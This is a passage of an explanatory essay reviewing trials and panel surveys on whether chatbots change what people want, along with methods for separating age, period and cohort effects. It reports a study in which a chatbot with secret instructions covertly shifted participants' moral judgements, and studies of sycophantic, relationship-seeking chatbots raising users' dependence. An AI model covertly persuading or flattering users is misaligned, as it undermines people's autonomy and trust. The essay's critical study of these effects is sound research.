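Levelling off is easy to confuse with fading. Suppose influence never fades, but the weekly push shrinks in proportion to the distance left to a maximum effect. While exposure lasts, the effect follows the same formula as before, with d equal to e divided by the maximum. For example, an initial push of 0.002 SD with a maximum of 0.01 SD produces the same figures as 20% fading. The two cases differ only after exposure stops. Influence that fades by 20% a week is almost gone after three months, while influence that has levelled off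 remains.

Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by surveying people several times during exposure and again after it ends. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed participants only once after assigning the feeds, at the end of the seven weeks. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that nobody knows whether the effect later grows or weakens.

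If 1% of past influence fades each week, half of it remains 69 weeks after exposure stops. A trial long enough to measure such slow change could lose many of its participants. Chen and Yang lost 24% of their students in 18 months, even though they paid about $30 for each follow-up survey.

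## Do month-long trials show chatbots changing what people want?

In several recent trials, people talked to a chatbot almost every day for three or four weeks. These trials provide fairly good evidence that using chatbots can make people want to use them more. They provide hardly any evidence about political preferences, mostly because the researchers measured other things.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

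*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they chose, which made nine groups. These conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

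The trial could have missed modest effects. With about 327 people per topic, the minimum detectable effect between two topics is roughly 0.22 SD, or 0.13 SD if people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so comparing them can't reveal any effect it had on everyone equally. The researchers acknowledged this lack of a group without ChatGPT, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*. That summary also reports that people who chatted for longer tended to depend more on the chatbot, but they chose how long to chat, so the dependence may have come first.

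Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, analyzed a different outcome from the same trial. On the first and last days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
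| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Across all groups combined, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, or about 0.15 SD. Shi and colleagues report 0.12 because they divide by the spread of individual changes instead of the spread of answers. The rise did not occur in the non-personal group, so a general cause such as news about AI is unlikely to explain it, and something about the conversations seems to have mattered.

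The size of the effect is less certain because the groups already differed at the start. If the groups were the same size, random assignment would produce a spread as wide as 20.2% to 31.6% only about four times in 1,000. Dropout may explain the difference. Only about half of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey stayed in the analysis, and people who disliked the idea of confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to leave the personal group.

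Shi and colleagues estimate that personal topics tripled the odds of choosing AI compared with non-personal ones (an odds ratio of 3.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.09 to 4.38). An odds ratio of that size would turn a 20% chance into a 43% chance. It probably overstates the effect, because it adjusts only for each person's first answer and the remaining participants may have differed in other ways. A more cautious estimate subtracts one group's change from the other's:

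11.6 − (−1.2) = 12.8 percentage points

That shift is still about 0.29 SD. The free-choice group moved nearly as far, although only 9.6% of its conversations involved emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Preferences can apparently shift without daily intimate conversation.

### A new want or a new belief?

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which 944 people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI model or another participant. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

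Most of that gap came from the people who talked to a person. Before the conversations, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had preferred AI. The preference for AI therefore rose by about 2 points after a conversation with AI and fell by about 17 after a conversation with a human. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two measurements, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, in these experiments, a pleasant conversation with a stranger seems to have increased the preference for people more than a conversation with AI increased the preference for AI.

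The results also suggest why preferences move. After talking to AI, people rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. If people turn to a chatbot because it proved more helpful than they expected, their change in preference is derived, meaning that a new belief caused it.

### Steering a chatbot towards friendship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot instead of the topic. Their 3,534 British participants each took part in one of two studies. In the first, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the second, 1,506 people had one conversation with a chatbot and answered further questions about a month later.

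A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which it transforms in successive layers before choosing its next word. The researchers looked for another list of numbers, v, that captures the difference between a companionable reply and a businesslike one. They trained it on about 16,000 pairs of such replies, adjusting v until adding it at one layer made companionable replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. During the trial, the model then calculated

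steered numbers = original numbers + λ × v

At λ = +1 the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and took a warm interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. Written instructions can produce similar styles, but users can often override those instructions by asking for a different tone. The styles produced by steering mostly persisted despite such requests.

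The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | +7.4 | Lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell with all versions, faster with friendlier ones |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose with all versions, faster with friendlier ones |
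| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

People enjoyed the friendly chatbots less as the weeks went by, but became sadder to leave them. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, which psychologists also observe in addiction.

The result for future companionship is the best evidence that chatbots changed what people want. The researchers assigned the versions at random and adjusted for people's earlier intentions, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 3.2 to 8.5 points. In the single-conversation study, friendliness had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later. Either one conversation was too little or its effect had faded.

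The evidence that wanting grew over time is weaker. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant the end of their access, so participants were answering about a bigger loss. The researchers also classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that friendly versions put one extra person in every 23 into this group. But they classified people only by the direction of change, so someone whose answers hardly moved could count.

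Engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked at moderate friendliness (about λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because a machine that claims a rich emotional life makes people uneasy. A trial comparing only the usual chatbot with the friendliest one could therefore have shown little difference and missed the peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale and put the median model released in 2025 at about λ = 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the most influential setting.

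The extra demand brought no measurable improvement in emotional health. The difference between friendly and cold versions was 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05), which rules out a benefit of 0.1 SD.

Steering towards friendliness also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users, so flattery may account for some of these effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues studied flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which includes a three-week study with a census-representative US sample. Users of a sycophantic chatbot became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their real social lives. Most people given a choice of reply styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

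### Changes that appear in every group

A five-day trial at Google DeepMind shows how easily a researcher could attribute such changes to the wrong cause. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group used a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations, another used one with a profile of the user drawn from a survey, and a third used one with no information about the user.

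People felt closer to the chatbot each day and found it more useful and competent. If the researchers had studied only the group whose chatbot had a memory, they might have concluded that being remembered makes people feel close. But closeness also rose by 0.15 points a session with the chatbot that remembered nothing, or 0.60 points from the first session to the fifth. With memory it rose by about 0.72 points. Only the difference between the two can be an effect of personalisation:

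0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12 points

The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so it could easily be zero.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the shared rise to repeated use. This is plausible for closeness, since people have to use a chatbot to grow close to it. It is less certain for participants' general views about AI, which also changed. By the end, they found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI (up 0.74 points) and to seek friendship from it (up 0.47). They had just been paid to spend five days discussing their relationships with a chatbot, and may have been reluctant to call such behaviour wrong. The trial cannot separate this reluctance from the effect of the conversations because it had no group that did something else. Personalisation seems to have held back one of the changes, because both personalised groups ended up less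 accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than the third group.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include a control group. For 21 days, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. But with only about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would usually miss effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The questions were also mainly about how people's social lives were going, and much less about what people wanted from their social lives.

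### Moral judgements after five minutes

The most direct test of whether chatbots can change moral preferences used short conversations and a follow-up two weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. The chatbot had secret instructions to change their minds about the act in four conversations, and chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs in the other four.

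The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Forty-seven people rated the acts again after 14 to 16 days, though the chatbot had argued for strictness with only 26 of them.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
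| Neutral subject (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The immediate shifts were about 1.25 points towards strictness and 0.5 points towards leniency. These effects appear to have lasted over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues say they also grew stronger, but the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third surveys.

Some of the drop from 7.48 to 6.81 would probably have happened without any persuasion. Extreme first answers tend to be followed by more moderate ones, because chance helped to make them extreme, and the chatbot always pushed in the same direction, arguing high ratings down and low ratings up. In the neutral conversations, high ratings held steady over five minutes, which suggests that the immediate effect of persuasion was real, but they fell significantly over the next two weeks.

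It is also unclear whether the conversations changed anyone's values. The acts included a judge hearing a friend's case and a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The chatbot had instructions to raise points such as situational pressure and whether the harm could be reversed. A participant could accept these points about one manager and still object to favouritism as much as before. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed little and inconsistently, which is also evidence against a deep change in values.

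Still, these cases are close to the political worry. If residents became more lenient toward a councillor who hires a cousin, they would have less reason to demand an inquiry. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence. But the experiment tested a chatbot that was told to persuade, so it doesn't show what ordinary chatbots do unprompted.

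### Where are the long political trials?

Most experiments on chatbots and politics are much shorter. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations that lasted seven minutes on average had sizeable effects on political behaviour, including petition signing. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* measured attitudes to the minimum wage and immigration immediately after the conversation. Neither study shows whether months of ordinary use would change what people want from government.

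There may be no published months-long trial that reports political or moral outcomes. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes five long controlled studies of chatbots. The longest lasted 12 weeks and measured intimacy and the sharing of personal information.

Kirk and colleagues have collected some of the missing data. Half of their participants spent the month debating British policy with a chatbot that argued for each proposal, rating their support for it before and after each conversation. Participants also discussed a moral dilemma each week. The researchers plan to publish their results on persuasion separately. Because people chose from a menu of 25 policies, the daily ratings may be better evidence of whether each debate was persuasive than of whether small changes accumulate.

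The evidence on chatbots so far resembles the evidence on Facebook, where the clearest change in what people wanted after leaving was that they wanted Facebook itself less. A stronger desire for AI companionship could matter politically if, for example, the breakfast reader began taking her complaints about the council to a chatbot instead of her neighbours, but none of these trials tested that.

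### From paid volunteers to the public

Payment makes people use chatbots in ways they otherwise might not. Shi and colleagues cite industry reports that emotional support accounts for roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose chatbots, compared with 43% in their personal group. But five or ten minutes a day is much less than the heaviest users choose to spend. Mitchell and colleagues add that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations.

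Kirk and colleagues matched their sample to the British population by age, gender and race, but everyone in it had volunteered for paid online research. Even if the effect were the same in everyone, its impact on the population would depend on how many people use chatbots in this way. In the survey before the trial, 8% of participants reported using AI for companionship or emotional support weekly and 4% daily. Suppose friendlier chatbots raised the desire for AI companionship by 5.8 points among these 12% and nobody else:

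change in the population average = 0.12 × 5.8 = 0.7 points out of 100

If the SD of answers is 30 points, that is only 0.02 SD, too little for most surveys to detect. The change would also be concentrated among younger people, who were more likely to use AI for company. Making today's fairly friendly models even friendlier would probably have a smaller effect, because the 5.8 points come from a comparison with unusually cold chatbots.

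The two four-week trials that found a greater desire for AI did not measure it again after the conversations stopped. If the effect shrank by 20% each week, about 40% of it would remain after four weeks. Surveys that follow ordinary users for a year can show whether such preferences last, but they lack random assignment.

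## What do surveys that follow the same people show?

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions in several rounds, called waves. Researchers do not decide who uses AI, so a panel survey cannot establish cause as firmly as a randomised trial can. But it can run for many years, and it records how people use AI when nobody pays them to.

### Comparing people with themselves

Heavy and light users of AI differ in ways that AI did not cause. *The Politics of AI*, which uses a Gallup panel of American workers, found that 27.8% of Democrats used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for education and other factors.

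A within-person model removes such differences, as long as they stay constant. For each person in each wave, it assumes that

attitude = personal level + shared change + b × AI use + random error

The personal level covers everything lasting about someone, such as their upbringing. Shared change is the movement common to everyone since the first wave, and b is the change in attitude that goes with one more hour of AI use a week. Subtracting a person's first answer from their second removes the personal level:

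change in attitude = shared change + b × change in AI use + change in error

Suppose a panel in the breakfast reader's town has only two members and two waves.

| Person | Hours of chatbot use a week | Interest in council news (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast reader | 1, then 5 | 8, then 6 |
| Neighbour | 6, then 6 | 4, then 3 |

In the first wave, the neighbour uses chatbots for five hours more than the reader and is four points less interested, which suggests a loss of 0.8 points per hour. His interest then falls by one point while his use stays the same, so that point is the shared change. The reader adds four hours and her interest falls by one point more than his, so b is −1 ÷ 4 = −0.25 points per hour. Chatbot use therefore accounts for only 1.25 points of the four-point gap (5 × 0.25), and the other 2.75 come from lasting differences between the two people. With only two people,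 the model fits perfectly whatever they answer, so a real estimate needs many more.

### What the subtraction leaves in

The reader may have lost interest in the council first and filled the spare time with a chatbot. Or a new job may have left her less time for local news and given her more reason to use AI. Both explanations involve a change between survey waves, so comparing her answers across waves doesn't rule them out.

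Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change people. A resident who is asked every year whether an auditor should check the council's accounts may start to follow the subject. Researchers call this panel conditioning, and they can check for it by asking a fresh sample the same questions. If 58% of the panel support the audit but only 54% of the fresh sample do, the gap probably comes from repeated questioning or from people dropping out of the panel.

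People are also poor witnesses to their own AI use. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) asked Americans for "just your impression" of how often they interact with AI, and 10% were not sure whether they ever read AI summaries in search results. Such errors do more damage in a within-person model, because people's use differs much more from other people's than from their own a year earlier. If the errors are random,

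estimated b = true b × variance of real changes ÷ (variance of real changes + variance of errors in the changes)

Suppose real changes in weekly use have an SD of one hour, and the errors in each report of use also have an SD of one hour. The variance of the real changes is 1, and the errors from two reports add up to a variance of 2. A true effect of −0.25 then appears as −0.25 × 1 ÷ 3, or about −0.08. A panel that relies on memory could therefore miss most of a real effect.

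### Which came first?

Cross-lagged models try to order cause and effect by using each wave to predict the next. With chatbot use and loneliness, the two equations are

later loneliness = r × earlier loneliness + p × earlier use + error

later use = s × earlier use + q × earlier loneliness + error

If only p is above zero, use seems to lead to loneliness, and if only q is, loneliness seems to lead to use.

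This can fail badly when a lasting trait affects both. Suppose shy people are always lonelier and always use chatbots more, but neither chatbot use nor loneliness affects the other. If shyness accounts for half the variation in each, every correlation between the measures is 0.5, within a wave or across waves. The model then gives

p = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33

and the same value for q. Both effects look substantial, and neither exists. They appear because a single answer about loneliness is an imperfect guide to someone's usual loneliness, and their chatbot use supplies some of the missing information.

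A newer version, the random-intercept model, requires at least three waves. It estimates each person's usual level, then tests whether someone who uses chatbots more than usual in one wave is lonelier than usual in the next. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to four waves of answers from 1,923 older Dutch adults. It found that more social internet use was followed by slightly less loneliness (−0.07 SD), and found no effect of loneliness on later social internet use.

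Even this version cannot rule out that a temporary event caused both changes. A break-up might lead someone to start using a chatbot within days and make them lonelier over several months, so the chatbot use appears to come first. A survey every four months can also miss an effect that appears and fades within a week.

### Chatbots and loneliness

The largest of the chatbot panels is Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). The researchers surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and measured loneliness in two ways.

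When emotional isolation was measured with a single question, isolation and chatbot use seemed to influence each other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

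In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that the broader measure reflects a stable self-image, which a technology would be slow to change. That is plausible, but the analyses were exploratory, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that break-ups in the study tended to precede a loss of social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between the two. Fortune (2026) describes a 28-day experiment in which half of the 12,365 French participants held personal conversations with chatbots. Its results also support the more worrying direction, that these conversations can leave people lonelier.

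Loneliness is a feeling, so the closest thing to a preference in this panel is how often people turned to chatbots for company. Individuals' use went up and down during the year, but the average did not change significantly. In each wave, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use.

### Who is left after a year?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a site where people chat with invented characters. About a year later, only 439 of them (37%) answered again. Roughly 704 of the 743 people lost had left Prolific, the survey company that the researchers recruited through, and could no longer be reached, so the main reason for the loss had little to do with chatbots. More than nine in ten of those still on Prolific answered again.

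The people who returned differed from those who had started. Someone who used chatbots one SD more intensively than average had 37% lower odds of returning, and someone with well-being one SD above average had 27% lower odds. Comparing each remaining participant's answers with their own earlier ones removes some of this bias, since a person who was always content shows no change, but it doesn't help if the people who changed most dropped out.

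Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, a standard method that estimates how likely each person was to return and uses that estimate to adjust the main results. The adjustment is most reliable when something affects whether people return but not the outcome under study. Here, people who had completed more tasks on Prolific were much more likely to return. But people who do a lot of paid survey work may also have less money or more time alone, either of which could affect their well-being.

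People quitting Character.AI also affects the results. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using it. Among the other 331, the number whose descriptions of their chatbots suggested companionship rose from 173 to 217. This increase leaves out everyone who quit, so it may not show a growing taste for AI company. If at least 45 of the 108 quitters (42%) had described their chatbots as companions at the start, the total among all 439 fell. Among continuing users, 52% did so at the start.

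The answers about companionship can't be compared directly between the first and second waves because the researchers changed the question. Participants picked one main reason for using chatbots in the first wave, but rated several reasons separately in the second.

Heavier chatbot use in the second wave was associated with lower well-being and less time spent with other people. The researchers measured time with other people only in that wave, so they could not tell whether chatbot use had reduced it or whether people with less company had turned to chatbots. Once they accounted for earlier well-being and later use, use in the first wave had no significant direct link with later well-being. The estimated indirect link, through continued use, was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

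### More dependent, less opinionated

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, followed up a five-week experiment from 2024. In that experiment, 89 people used a chatbot daily for social and emotional purposes and 60 used AI as they normally would. About 14 months after the experiment began, 114 of the 149 people completed another survey.

| Measure | Before the experiment | After five weeks | After about 14 months |
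|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |
| Motivation to use AI (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |

Dependence on AI rose while both positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. AI may have become a habit that people no longer had strong feelings about. If the same happened with feeds that crowd out local news, people could come to rely on them without ever deciding that they approved. But dependence was still near the bottom of its scale, and it rose for only 41% of participants.

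Motivation comes closest to measuring what people want, because it covers how much they turn to AI for information, entertainment, company or escape. It rose during the experiment and then fell back, so it barely changed over the whole period. Researchers would have reported growing demand for AI if they had only the first two waves, and shrinking demand if they had only the last two.

The panel can't show whether AI use caused any of these shifts. Suh and colleagues changed their scale for AI use between waves, so they could not compare each person's change in dependence with their change in use. They also acknowledge that AI systems changed a great deal during the year. The people who dropped out were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition (74% against 47%), so the rise in dependence might have been larger in the full group.

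The sample was also too small to detect small differences between the people who had used chatbots for emotional purposes and the others. The two groups did not differ significantly a year later, but with 69 people in one and 45 in the other, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.54 SD or more.

### Panels on political attitudes

No published panel appears to link individuals' recorded use of AI to their political or moral attitudes. The closest study, *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025), looks instead at the threat AI poses to people's jobs. It used students' fields of study and job advertisements to estimate how exposed their likely future jobs were to AI, and compared each student's answers over time across 29 waves of the British Election Study's internet panel from 2017 to 2024.

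A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a rise of 0.007 to 0.019 points in support for redistribution on a five-point scale, depending on how Inglese measured exposure. These models did not control for changes over time shared by all students, so a general shift to the left could have contributed. A second analysis did, and compared attitudes before and after ChatGPT's release. Across five outcomes and three measures of exposure, two of the 15 results were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

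*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the opposite pattern in Western Europe, where people in jobs more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution. Lasting differences between workers could explain the conflict, since many exposed jobs are well paid. In either case, someone who wants more redistribution because AI may take their job is responding to a new belief about their prospects, which tells us little about how using a chatbot affects political preferences.

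*Diverging associations of traditional versus social media with government trust*, by Borukhson, Fegert and Lorenz-Spreen, analyses 20 survey waves from the US and Germany. It is limited evidence on whether AI systems change preferences, because trust in government is largely a belief about how government behaves, and knowing that someone gets news from social media does not reveal what a recommender showed them.

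### What an adequate panel would need

A better panel would log AI use automatically, with participants' permission, and save what the systems showed them at the time. A chatbot may answer the same question differently from one month to the next, and researchers usually can't recover old answers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Carnegie proposes putting a wide range of questions to chatbots every day or week, which would give a panel a record of how the systems changed. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* similarly linked repeated surveys to the content of news about ChatGPT, and found that reading the news did not change people's views of ChatGPT's effect on society.

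The sample should come from random postal addresses, which would also keep out most automated respondents. Recruiting online can distort what the survey measures. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* found that Germans recruited through Meta used ChatGPT more than those from a general population survey.

Non-users are essential because they help estimate the change they share with users. Some may also start using AI during the study, which would give researchers a record of their attitudes beforehand. In the Pew survey, a fifth of the US adults who did not use chatbots said they were at least somewhat likely to start within a year. A panel that begins after most of them have started will lack that record.

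Yearly survey waves would be suitable for tracking slow change, provided the questions stay the same. Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot in 2024 and whether they "ever use" one in 2026, so the rise from 33% to 49% may partly reflect the new wording. When a question has to change, researchers can ask both versions in the same wave. The political questions should cover support for oversight and willingness to act when an institution fails.

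Such a panel would have to be large. Suppose researchers want to detect a gap of 0.05 SD after five years between people whose AI use has grown and an equal number whose use has not. If the correlation between first and last answers is 0.6, they need about 4,000 people in each group at the end. If 15% of members leave each year, only 44% remain after five years, so the panel must start with about 18,000 people. Adding AI logs to an existing election panel would cost less than building a new one, and the existing panel would already have years of answers from before chatbots were common.

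Even then, the model would subtract the effects of ambient exposure, because they are part of the shared change. The panel would also need to recruit people as they turn 18, or it would follow an ageing group and miss new generations.

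## Are people changing, or are new generations replacing old ones?

A panel that doesn't add people as they turn 18 could miss most of a change in public opinion, because much of the change may come from new generations replacing old ones. Researchers call this cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born in the same year or span of years. In *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, Ryder (1985) calls the process "demographic metabolism". A society outlives its members because new cohorts keep arriving, and each one gives the society a chance to change.

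Downey (2026) estimates that generational replacement accounts for all of the national decline in Americans' opposition to assisted dying. The study used the General Social Survey (GSS), which has questioned samples of US adults since 1972. Opposition to letting doctors end the life of an incurable patient who asks for it was more than 40% in the earliest birth cohorts and 20% among people born in 2006. Within cohorts, opposition has generally grown since 1990.

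### Splitting a change in two

Suppose 42% of adults in a town support recall votes, which would let residents remove a councillor before the next election. Twelve years later, 49.6% do. In the meantime, a fifth of the original adults have died, and the same number of young people have turned 18.

| Group | Share of adults | Support at the start | Support at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who died, then those who replaced them | 20% | 30% | 60% |
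| Adults present throughout | 80% | 45% | 47% |

The total rose by 7.6 points, which we can divide as follows:

replacement = 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 6.0 points

changed minds = 0.8 × (47 − 45) = 1.6 points

Replacement therefore accounted for nearly four-fifths of the rise. The 1.6 points are a net figure. Many residents may have switched in each direction, and researchers would need a panel to count them. But they can estimate the two parts from a repeated cross-section by comparing people born in the same years across successive surveys, though migration makes the estimate less exact.

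Generational replacement is slow. If adult life lasts about 60 years, new adults replace roughly one in 60 adults each year. Even a gap of 30 percentage points between the adults who die and those who replace them moves the overall percentage by only half a point a year. A much faster shift means people are changing their minds.

Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, compared differences between cohorts with changes within them for 283 GSS variables from 1972 to 2018. The differences between cohorts were larger for 195 variables (69%). But confidence in the press, Congress, banks and the executive branch changed more within cohorts than between them, as did opinions on taxing the rich. These exceptions matter for the worry about political correction because adults evidently revise their views of the institutions that govern them.

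### Why age, year and birth year are hard to separate

The residents who stayed in the town also grew 12 years older, and that alone might have changed their views. Researchers distinguish age effects, which come from getting older, from period effects, which affect everyone at a particular time, and cohort effects, which come from growing up at a particular time. An effect of AI on people of all ages would be a period effect.

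Age equals the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Two people born in the same year and surveyed in the same year therefore cannot differ in age.

Imagine that the town has measured interest in council news on a scale from 0 to 100 for decades. Each generation's interest rises by 3 points a decade. Yet 30-year-olds today are 2 points less interested than 30-year-olds were ten years ago. Following one generation for a decade changes its age and the year, while comparing 30-year-olds a decade apart changes the year and the birth year:

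age effect + period effect = 3

period effect + cohort effect = −2

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many answers fit equally well.

| Explanation | Age effect per decade | Period effect per decade | Cohort effect per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing changes nothing | 0 | +3 | −5 |
| The times change nothing | +3 | 0 | −2 |
| Generations do not differ | +5 | −2 | 0 |

In the first row, changing times have been raising everyone's interest, while in the last row they have been lowering it and ageing hides the decline. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, point out that even an infinitely large sample could not show which row is correct.

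The same uncertainty affects a well-known decline in trust. Downey found that the share of Americans who think most people can be trusted fell by about 30 points between people born in the 1940s and those born 60 years later, or 5 points a decade. Downey's analysis divides the change into cohort and period effects, leaving out age, and finds almost no period effect, so each generation's trust stayed about level over time. But if trust naturally grows by 2 points a decade as people age, a period effect must have lowered everyone's trust by 2 points a decade to offset that growth, and the cohort effect is −3 points a decade instead of −5. Hout also left age out of the main comparison, although a check for age patterns found significant signs of them in only 25 of the 283 variables.

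### What each remedy assumes

Every way of separating the three effects adds an assumption from outside the data.

| Remedy | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|
| Leave out age, period or cohort | The omitted one has no steady effect |
| Merge two neighbouring groups, such as two cohorts | Those groups are exactly alike |
| Fit a hierarchical model | The way the model treats cohorts or periods does not distort the trend |
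| Measure the causes | They have measured every route by which age, period or cohort acts |
| Set bounds | An effect stays within a stated size, direction or shape |

Fosse and Winship warn that small changes in which groups researchers merge can greatly alter the results. A hierarchical model typically treats each cohort's difference from the average as random variation, which can pull a steady trend across cohorts towards zero. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, fitted such models to three national surveys to study who does not use the internet. Differences between cohorts were less consistent than the patterns for age and period. The method might produce that result by itself, so they added a bounding analysis that assumed, among other things, that non-use rises with age and falls over time.

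In principle, researchers could estimate these effects by measuring the routes through which they act. If age affected interest in council news only through home ownership and parenthood, for example, a researcher could estimate its effect through those two routes. But *An assessment and extension of the mechanism-based approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) explains that this requires a complete set of routes for at least one of the three effects, and correct models of how those routes work. Nobody could be confident of having a complete list for something as broad as growing up with AI.

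Bounding gives a range for each effect instead of a single value. If ageing adds between 0 and 2 points of interest a decade, the town's two equations imply a period effect between +1 and +3 and a cohort effect between −5 and −3. Under the weaker assumption that neither the ageing effect nor the period effect is negative, the cohort effect must lie between −5 and −2.

However, that weaker assumption is useless for detecting a period effect of AI, because it rules out in advance that the period effect has reduced interest. According to the equations, the period effect is negative only if ageing raises interest by more than 3 points a decade, so anyone who suspects a negative effect would have to defend that claim about ageing. Evidence about ageing from before AI could make the claim more or less believable.

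The problem also affects only steady trends. Fosse and Winship show that researchers can still identify bends and jumps. If interest at every age began to fall faster in 2023, researchers could detect the change without knowing the true slope before or after it. In a different approach, Fosse and Winship (2023) compare the paths that whole cohorts follow over time, without trying to separate the effects of age, period and cohort.

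### How settled are adults' attitudes?

If adults rarely change their minds for good, replacement must drive most long-run change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested this by comparing two simple models:

active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences

settled dispositions: answer now = settled view + temporary influences

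If people actively update their views, a change lasts until something else changes their mind, but if they have settled dispositions, they return to their usual view. Kiley and Vaisey tested this with General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014, in which people answered three times over four years. If people update, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does, whereas if their views are settled, both should predict it equally well.

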